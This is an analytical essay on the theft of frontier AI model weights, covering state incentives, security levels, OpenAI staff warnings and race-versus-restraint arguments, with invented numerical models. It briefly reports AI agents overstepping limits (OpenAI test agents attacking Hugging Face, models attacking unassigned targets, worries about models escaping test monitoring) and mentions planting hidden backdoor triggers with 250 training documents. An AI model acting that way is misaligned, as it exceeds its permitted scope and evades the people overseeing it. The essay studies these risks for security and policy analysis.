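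China would also have reason to distrust a stolen model. Researchers have planted hidden triggers in models using as few as 250 training documents, and a leak of Anthropic's code in March revealed a routine for corrupting models built to copy its product. Chinese engineers could test a stolen model for months and still miss a trigger. That risk is a stronger argument against putting the model in charge of a weapon than against using it to look for software flaws, because people can check each flaw it reports.

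However, Lohn thinks the motives for theft are growing. The best models have begun to give an advantage in hacking, and China could only find out what the restricted Mythos Preview could do by stealing it. Anthropic's backlog of unfixed flaws made the company an even more tempting target. This is one expert's view, and much of his evidence is public conduct that a secret programme might contradict. Still, his evidence makes theft for a specific purpose, such as hacking, look more likely than theft to win a race to superintelligence.

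### Which advantages a theft removes

A lead gives a developer time to make its models safer before anyone else has something comparable. Theft removes that time if the stolen model is itself dangerous, because the rival can use it at once without safeguards. If the danger lies in a more powerful successor, the developer may still have time. If the rival can't improve its copy and would need 12 months to build a better model of its own, the developer could pause for most of a year without being overtaken. But if the rival can improve the copy at half the developer's speed, it would be three months ahead after a six-month pause. To test which case is closer to the truth, the developer could give an outside team the weights of one of its older models and computing power like the rival's, but none of its methods, and time how long the team takes to match the model that came next.

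The military advantage probably disappears faster, at least in hacking. AISI's simulated break-ins used so little computing power that a state with a sixteenth of the leader's chips could still attack many targets. Surveillance of a whole population, or a long war in which AI plans many operations at once, would depend more on how many copies of the model a state can run. Testers could compare how many targets the same model breaks into with the full computing budget and with a sixteenth of it. If the results are close, the leader's extra chips give it little advantage in hacking.

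A secret theft should do much less damage to the developer's business. The thief can't openly sell a model that its developer might recognise, and would need chips to serve customers. Cheap Chinese models that anyone can download are a more obvious threat, yet Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If the developer's prices and sales fall when a comparable Chinese model comes out, but not in the months after a theft that only later becomes known, that would be evidence that its commercial lead depends on public competition.

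Research speed is the advantage the leader is most likely to keep, because it depends on chips and methods as well as on the model. Epoch AI expects that companies that can run more copies of the best AI will eventually speed up their research relative to competitors, which could widen the gap even if the ratio of chips stays the same. A developer could test this by cutting the number of copies working on a research project to a sixteenth and measuring how much the work slows. If it slows only slightly, a thief with few chips could keep pace for some time, but if it slows a lot, the thief would have to keep stealing each new model to stay level.

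## Whether assuming theft weakens security

A developer that has already lost one model to theft still has good reason to guard the next. But people who think theft is inevitable may see security spending as a waste and cut it, which would make theft as easy as they expected.

### How the prediction can make itself true

Suppose a theft would cause a loss of 40, as in the earlier examples, and a measure that costs 2 would lower the chance of theft from 90 to 60 per cent. The measure would save 12 on average, so it is well worth buying. But a manager who thinks a determined state will get in anyway may expect it to lower the chance only to 88 per cent, which would save 0.8, so he doesn't buy it. When a theft comes to light, he feels vindicated. But the theft tells him nothing about the measure, because both estimates put the chance of theft without it at 90 per cent.

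Putting the work off can have the same effect. A post on ailabwatch, a blog about AI companies' safety policies, criticised the companies for publishing plans that reached only SL3 or SL4 even for powerful AI. The post accepted that stronger security wasn't necessary yet, but argued that a company can't simply start operating at SL5 once it needs to. If a company neglects SL5 for years because it looks unachievable, it may be unable to reach SL5 by the time it has a model that needs that much protection.

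The objection to assuming theft holds only where security would have helped. If a state would get the weights whatever the company did, the assumption is correct for that state, and spending less on stopping it would not change the outcome.

### Four kinds of attacker

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, describes people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or at least that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. Brundage calls this view reasonable. Attackers need to succeed only once, have many ways in and can spend enormous sums. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though Iran had taken serious steps to protect it.

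The complaint about cost may be right or wrong for any given measure. But it is a plain mistake to conclude, from the fact that security can't stop the strongest attacker, that it can't stop anyone. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* rates keeping ordinary cybercriminals out of an AI project as "difficult but not extraordinarily difficult", and keeping out a state as extremely difficult. The figures below are invented, but they show how much that difference can matter:

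| Attacker | Number that try | Chance each succeeds, weak security | Chance each succeeds, strong security | Expected thieves, weak | Expected thieves, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gangs | 10 | 20% | 1% | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Leading cybercrime syndicates | 5 | 40% | 6% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Less capable states | 4 | 60% | 20% | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Top-tier states | 2 | 95% | 85% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Total | 21 | | | 8.3 | 2.9 |

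Strong security barely helps against the top-tier states, but it cuts the expected number of thieves by about two-thirds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one attacker gets the weights is almost 100 per cent with weak security and 99 per cent with strong security. Someone who asks only whether the weights will be stolen would therefore see almost no benefit from strong security.

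If Anthropic and OpenAI are near SL3, they are already better protected against criminals than the weak column shows, and they would gain most against less capable states. But they would have to keep improving their security to maintain their current protection, since attack tools are getting cheaper.

Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, isn't concerned about weaker thieves because he thinks it very unlikely that they could steal weights, and he says that states would be "worse and scarier" in any case. Suppose he is right about the harm, and a theft by a top-tier state does 30 units of damage while any other theft does 2. Strong security then lowers the expected damage by 23 per cent, from 69.8 to 53.4. That reduction is much less than two-thirds but still worth having, and more than a third of it comes from the ten-point improvement against the top-tier states.

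### When a measure isn't worth its cost

A particular security measure can do more harm than good. Brundage thinks the main drawback is delay, since a company that lets fewer employees use the weights has fewer people who can contribute to the project. He thinks a company whose competitors are only months behind could not accept a measure that halved the speed of its research. Safety work would slow down too, because researchers who study how to control a model need to run many experiments on it.

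But a company that judges security measures one at a time can reject measures that are worth taking together. Suppose an attacker has three ways in, and each costs 3 to close. Closing one or two leaves the chance of theft at 90 per cent, while closing all three lowers it to 40 per cent. A manager who considers each separately will close none of them, because closing one alone doesn't reduce the risk, even though closing all three would cost 9 and save 20.

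A company may also bear little of the loss from a theft. Brundage points out that if the public never hears of the theft, the company may suffer no harm, although its users and national security do. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted wanted public investment in security measures that companies "cannot justify commercially". They ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI highest for importance. Such a strategy could lower *p* even if companies did not change their defences.

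### Whether state-proof security exists

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote of "fully state-proof security", and a commenter called jbash replied that there was no such thing. Greenblatt dropped the word "fully" and said he meant security that would give even a top-priority Chinese effort an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. He said this roughly corresponded to SL5.

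At first jbash took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three highest priorities overall, and said that nobody could protect against that, "short of just not creating the target". Greenblatt had meant one of the year's three highest-priority cyberattacks. He cited RAND's description of such an operation, which has the equivalent of about 1,000 leading experts, several years, up to $1 billion, and a state's legal cover and ability to intercept communications. jbash acknowledged the misunderstanding but still didn't think it reasonable to expect to protect a file in use against such an attacker for two years.

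The commenter also doubted that companies would adopt the measures RAND describes, especially isolated networks and strict control of suppliers. This doubt came from experience in the security profession, where clients had asked for a high level of assurance, rejected what it required, and then treated a much weaker substitute as equivalent. The commenter didn't claim that the measures were unnecessary.

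That prediction is the part of the argument most likely to be self-fulfilling, because a manager who hears it has less reason to go first. The technical disagreement is harder to judge, and RAND's experts were just as divided. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder a leading state's top-priority operation.

Brundage is more hopeful about a file in use, because most people who use a model, including most researchers, need its answers and not the weights. He compares weights to the private keys used to certify the identity of websites. Those keys would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while much of the internet depends on them. But a key is small enough to fit inside one sealed device, whereas a frontier model has to run on many chips. Brundage wants to make stealing the weights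 cost far more than training a comparable model, but that might not deter a state that lacks the chips to train one.

Even Greenblatt's standard leaves considerable risk. If the chance of theft is 10 to 20 per cent in every two-year period, the chance of at least one theft in six years is 27 to 49 per cent, so a developer that met the standard would still have to prepare for theft. Security that fell short of it could still keep out most of the attackers in the table. Another commenter asked jbash whether it would be better to focus on limiting harm after a theft or on persuading companies to adopt unprecedented security. Most developers should do some of both. But for a model that would be catastrophic in a rival state's hands, the answer that best fits jbash's view is jbash's own remark about not creating the target.

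### The warnings at OpenAI

In a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that some staff had raised security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and had taken them to its leaders and board. Some of those staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

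OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. It kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the closed environments in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the company did not always check the changes.

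Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He said that moving fast mattered more to them than being secure, even from America's greatest adversaries.

OpenAI answered that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and so invests heavily in security. It said that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository doesn't contain the weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. If so, the weaknesses that staff described are a greater risk to methods and plans than to weights.

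The New York Times has reported similar complaints in an article that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Two employees say they emailed executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The warning was more about models escaping than about spies getting in, but it shows how executives weighed a precaution against a release date. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took such concerns seriously and recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

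Both reports rely heavily on unnamed employees, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the complaints come from several people over several years and are mostly consistent.

### Fatalism or competition

The evidence favours competition as the main cause of the weakness. Neither report describes a manager who rejected a security measure because they thought a state would get in anyway. The executives talked about deadlines. Their critics also point to competitive pressure. Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security, for example, told the Times that OpenAI seemed to have focused "more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure".

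Some managers may have thought that a theft wouldn't do much harm. In The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), an executive says it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned the technology. That view was easier to defend for the models of 2024 than it is for current ones.

OpenAI's response to two security incidents also counts against fatalism, since a fatalist who learns that his defences are weak should see even less point in spending on them. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems. OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face the same month. In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

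On 2 November, after Reuters had asked for comment, OpenAI announced another round of attacks on its own defences, with help from Cathedral, a security firm that had said days earlier that it had hacked into Anthropic. OpenAI made these efforts amid damaging publicity and while planning to sell shares to the public. It apparently neglected security when the work would have delayed a product, and devoted more resources to it once poor security threatened the business.

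Fatalism can still make competition worse. If experts say that nothing will stop China, a manager facing a deadline can cite them to justify a decision he already wanted to make.

### Where the assumption has led to more effort

In ordinary computing, engineers who assume a breach usually add defences. The US government's move to zero trust is one example, and the switch to stronger encryption is another. In December 2026 the NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read once they could. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies backed the government's call for the switch, which American and British officials want completed by the start of 2031. Stronger encryption can protect future messages even if a spy has already collected earlier ones. Similarly,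 a developer that thinks a spy has its current model can still protect the next one.

The expectation of theft has also led to calls for more security inside AI companies. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after a hacker had taken details about GPT-4, although OpenAI said the hacker had reached only company-wide Slack channels. OpenAI dismissed him the following spring. Fortune (2024) notes that the company denied any connection with the memo, and that another outlet reported he had allegedly leaked information to journalists.

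OpenAI has responded to doubts about existing defences by asking for more help. Hale (2026), in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, reports that the company was raising the rewards it pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems.

These cases show that people can expect theft and still work harder at security, but not that expecting theft usually has this effect. US agencies adopted zero trust partly because an executive order required it. The effect also depends on how much theft people assume. A company that believes a rival has its current model has more reason to guard the next one, which is the only lead it has left to protect. Assuming theft gives a company a reason to cut its security budget only if it believes a rival will get every model as soon as it exists, which would make guarding the next one pointless, and that belief needs far stronger evidence than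 the first.

### Accepting the costs of the premise

One way to judge whether people sincerely believe that weights will be stolen is to check whether they accept the implications that go against their interests. A company that says no defence can stop a state from stealing its weights should be more reluctant to train models that would be dangerous in that state's hands, and should help pay to prepare defenders. It should also stop citing its lead over that state as a reason to hurry, since by its own reasoning the state could steal that lead. If the company calls theft inevitable only when someone proposes an inconvenient security rule, it is probably making an excuse.

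By this standard, jbash is consistent, because jbash thinks protection is impossible and accepts giving up a great deal by suggesting that the target not be created. The leaders DePue describes are inconsistent, if he is right about them, because they hurry to beat their competitors and leave the results within reach of a hostile state. Anthropic's record is mixed. It weakened its promise to pause, but later delayed a training run partly to protect the weights.

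People who think they can keep the weights safe should also be willing to work more slowly and to let outsiders try to steal them. Brundage would have well-funded testers try repeatedly, and would require several people to approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre.

A company that fails this test may still be right that a state could steal its models. Its insincerity is a reason to ask for its estimates of *p* and *L* and to have someone else check them.

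## Why the same premise leads some to race and others to restraint

People who agree that a rival can steal American models still disagree about whether to hurry. In 2024 Marc Andreessen, quoted in Situational Awareness, assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of American AI research and code, and he defended publishing models openly. The commenter jbash also thought nobody could keep weights from a determined state, and suggested not creating them.

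### A short lead, read two ways

David Sacks, an investor who advised Donald Trump on AI until May 2026 and still co-chairs his council of science advisers, gave the best-known argument for hurrying in June 2026. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was arguing against a regulator that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He accepted that Anthropic's Mythos was like a cyber weapon, but described the wider alarm as almost a "moral panic". Sacks, who thinks the risks can be managed, said in September that if America paused all development, the Chinese "will race ahead", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

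In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from early oversight. Abiri argues that this is true only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

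Abiri doubts all three, and has the most data on the first. In January 2024 the best American model was 9.3 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on a site where users compare chatbots. By February 2025 the lead had shrunk to 1.7 per cent, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Abiri concludes that if a lead disappears within months, a country that gives up oversight to gain one accepts permanent risks for temporary benefits.

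Those figures are old, and preferences between chatbots are weak evidence of ability in hacking or research. Most estimates from 2026 put China several months behind, so the gap has neither closed nor grown to years. Abiri is less convincing on the second condition, since Anthropic's delayed training run shows that serious precautions can set a developer back at least six weeks.

Sacks and Abiri both expect the American lead to be short. Sacks infers that the United States can't give up any of it, while Abiri infers that keeping it isn't worth much sacrifice. Each conclusion depends on a further belief about what a country can do with a lead of a few months.

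### Four positions

Beliefs about security and advice about speed can be combined in four ways:

| | Race | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights can be held** | Secure the models and build quickly, because the country that pays for the lead will keep it. (Aschenbrenner) | Use a lead that nobody can steal to pay for caution. (Amodei) |
| **Weights can't be held** | Keep building, because the rival will have today's model anyway and stopping would also hand it tomorrow's. (Zuckerberg in 2024, who wanted to publish the models too) | Don't build what would be intolerable in a rival's hands, because building it arms the rival. (jbash) |

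The names fit only roughly, because Amodei wants weights to be defensible but doesn't claim that Anthropic's already are, and Zuckerberg wrote more about openness than about speed.

Security affects how much a country risks by pausing. A country that can keep its models to itself can use part of its lead for testing and still be ahead, but if a rival can improve a stolen copy, it may overtake that country during the pause. The top right position is easy to miss because better security sounds like preparation for a race.

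Aschenbrenner uses this reasoning too, although he wants to race. In Situational Awareness he writes that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. He would save that margin for the last and most dangerous stage of development, whereas Amodei wants to start slowing down now.

In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but he puts the American lead at six to 12 months. To gain that time, either China has to slow down as well or the lead has to grow. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backs limits on chip exports, stronger protection against model theft and measures against distillation. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with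 China as a now or never moment* describes a scenario in which closing the gaps in chip controls and curbing distillation gives America a lead of 12 to 24 months.

That would be long enough if the forecast is right, but the forecast comes from a company that would benefit commercially from most of these measures. A longer lead also wouldn't oblige anyone to use the extra time for safety. A government that thinks every month counts when it is nine months ahead may still think so when it is 24 months ahead.

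Amodei's change of mind shows how little views on weight security determine whether someone favors racing or restraint. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei considered a slowdown essentially impossible because autocracies would keep developing AI. By September he was proposing one, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Neither reason concerns whether a company can guard its weights. He had come to fear the technology more, but in November he still insisted that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

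### What leakage does to the incentive to race

Economists have studied a milder version of this problem since at least 1962, when Kenneth Arrow published *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. New knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, and model weights are an extreme case. Because inventors usually capture only part of the value of what they discover, Arrow concluded that private companies would do less research than is best for society.

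Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin worked out the effect for two competing firms in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). Each firm does research to lower its production costs, and a share β of the benefit leaks to the other. If the firms do amounts *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> of research, the first firm's cost per unit is

*A* − *x*<sub>1</sub> − β*x*<sub>2</sub>,

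where *A* is the cost without any research. Research gets more expensive the more of it a firm does. The firms first choose how much research to do and then compete for customers. The table solves the model for one set of values (*a* − *A* = 70 and *b*γ = 2, in the original notation):

| Share that leaks | Research per firm, if each decides alone | Research per firm, if they decide together |
|---|---|---|
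| None | 20 | 8.75 |
| Half | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| All | 10 | 28 |

When firms decide alone how much research to do, full leakage halves the amount, because part of each firm's spending helps its competitor. When two firms decide together and share their profits, they do more research if everything leaks, because each unit helps both. They do less if nothing leaks, because much of the gain would come from taking each other's customers.

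For AI, the second column supports part of the case for restraint, since a country that expects its models to be stolen has less reason to pay for them. The third column shows how an agreement could backfire. Two rivals that only pooled their research could end up going faster, so an agreement meant to slow AI has to set a limit. Arrow, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin all treated reduced research as a loss to society, but someone who thinks the research is dangerous would welcome the reduction.

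The model fits companies better than states, but the risk of theft seems to do little to discourage AI companies from racing. A secret theft may leave the developer with nearly all of its revenue while the country loses most of its military advantage. Aschenbrenner similarly calls security a "tragedy of the commons", because a measure that slows one laboratory by 10 per cent hurts it against its competitors, even though the country would gain if every laboratory adopted it. Leakage can therefore make racing a bad choice for a country without discouraging its companies from doing it.

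### Two countries and one lead

Suppose country A is deciding whether to race for a new capability. Being the only holder would be worth 100, and haste would add risks that cost 30. If a share *s* of the gain leaks to country B, racing is worth

100(1 − *s*) − 30.

Racing is worth 20 to A if half the gain leaks, zero if 70 per cent leaks, and −20 if 90 per cent leaks. If holding back is worth nothing either way, A should stop racing once more than 70 per cent leaks.

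But holding back has a cost if B builds the capability by itself. Say that being behind would cost A 50, and that there is a chance *q* of B getting there without A's model. Holding back is then worth −50*q*, and racing is better while

*s* < 0.7 + 0.5*q*.

If *q* is 50 per cent, the threshold rises to 95 per cent, and A should race even though 90 per cent of the gain will leak. If *q* is only 10 per cent, the threshold is 75 per cent and A should hold back. If *q* is above 60 per cent, A should race however much of the gain leaks.

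A third choice is to build the capability but take six months longer over it. Suppose this reduces the added risk from 30 to 10 and costs 5 in delay, and that A loses a further 50 if B overtakes it in the meantime. Against a rival a year behind that can't steal the model, I put the chance of being overtaken at zero. Against one that is two months behind, or one that has a copy and can improve it, let it be 60 per cent:

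| Situation | *q* | Full speed | Six months slower | Not building | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% leaks, rival a year behind | 50% | 60 | 75 | −25 | Slower |
| 10% leaks, rival two months behind | 50% | 60 | 45 | −25 | Full speed |
| 90% leaks | 50% | −20 | −35 | −25 | Full speed |
| 90% leaks | 10% | −20 | −35 | −5 | Not building |

The same calculation produces all four positions. Good security supports caution in the first row and speed in the second. Poor security supports speed in the third row and abstention in the fourth. The numbers are invented, and the third row favors speed only narrowly. If B would also use a stolen copy to do A more than 5 units of damage, A should not build in that case either.

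### The beliefs that divide the camps

The value of *q* depends on whether the rival could reach the same capabilities without theft. In May 2026, Sacks warned that Chinese models could have advanced hacking abilities within six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*. If he meant abilities like those of Mythos, his estimate was probably a little early, since late in the year 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equivalent "within months", but few people doubt that one will come.

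How soon it comes depends partly on US policy. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027. China's largest channel for getting these chips is renting them, which US rules allowed when the piece appeared. American policy can therefore lower *q* over any given period, and anyone who thinks every month counts should want it to. As an adviser, Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. Abiri is more sceptical of chip controls and thinks they have led Chinese developers to do more with less computing power.

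A second belief concerns whether to fear the rival or the technology more. Sacks told CBS News that if companies can't control AI, "then don't do it". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said much the same in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026): "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." They disagree about whether developers will keep control. Sacks expects they will, which leaves China as the main danger. To Casar, it matters little who holds the weights of a system that nobody can control.

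People also disagree about whether being first brings a lasting advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks that even a few months' lead in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model leads to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Abiri concedes that racing might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence.

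Project Glasswing offers a little evidence that a short lead can have lasting benefits. The flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox stay fixed now that other companies have similar models. The lead helped because defenders got the model before the public did. This supports reaching new capabilities early and then being careful with them, but it doesn't show whether a lead of the same length would win a war.

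The last belief is about international agreements. The AI critic Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, wants America to consider working with China instead of starting a cold war that nobody clearly wins. So far there is little evidence to support him. Abiri, who also favours cooperation, notes that the only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first international summit on AI safety, was to meet again. China has also felt pressure to compete, and dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its 2023 rules for generative AI.

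Amodei wants to combine security with restraint, but the chip limits that would make a slowdown feasible also make it harder to persuade Beijing to join one. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". That reading is hostile, but Amodei does want to keep the American lead. *The Manhattan Trap* goes further and suggests that a lead China couldn't steal might provoke an attack.

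Each of these beliefs could change with evidence:

| Question | Finding that should move those who race | Finding that should move those who favour restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Would the rival get there without theft? | China falls well behind after losing access to American chips and model outputs. | China matches a new kind of American model that it had no chance to copy. |
| Is the rival the main danger? | Models keep attacking targets nobody gave them, even at careful companies. | Outside evaluators with full access find that several generations of stronger models stay under control. |
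| Does being first bring a lasting gain? | The leader's advantages vanish as soon as others catch up. | A few months of sole use leave a country safer, or faster at research, for years. |
| Can agreements hold? | Both countries keep to a limit that inspectors can check. | One country delays a dangerous model and the other uses the time to overtake it. |

People would react differently to the same news about security. If testers showed that even a leading state could no longer steal the weights, Aschenbrenner would have one less reason to fear racing, while Amodei would have more time for caution. If China turned out to have had every American model for a year, jbash's advice would look wiser to people who think China depends on theft, but those who think China can now improve its copies on its own would see a reason to hurry.
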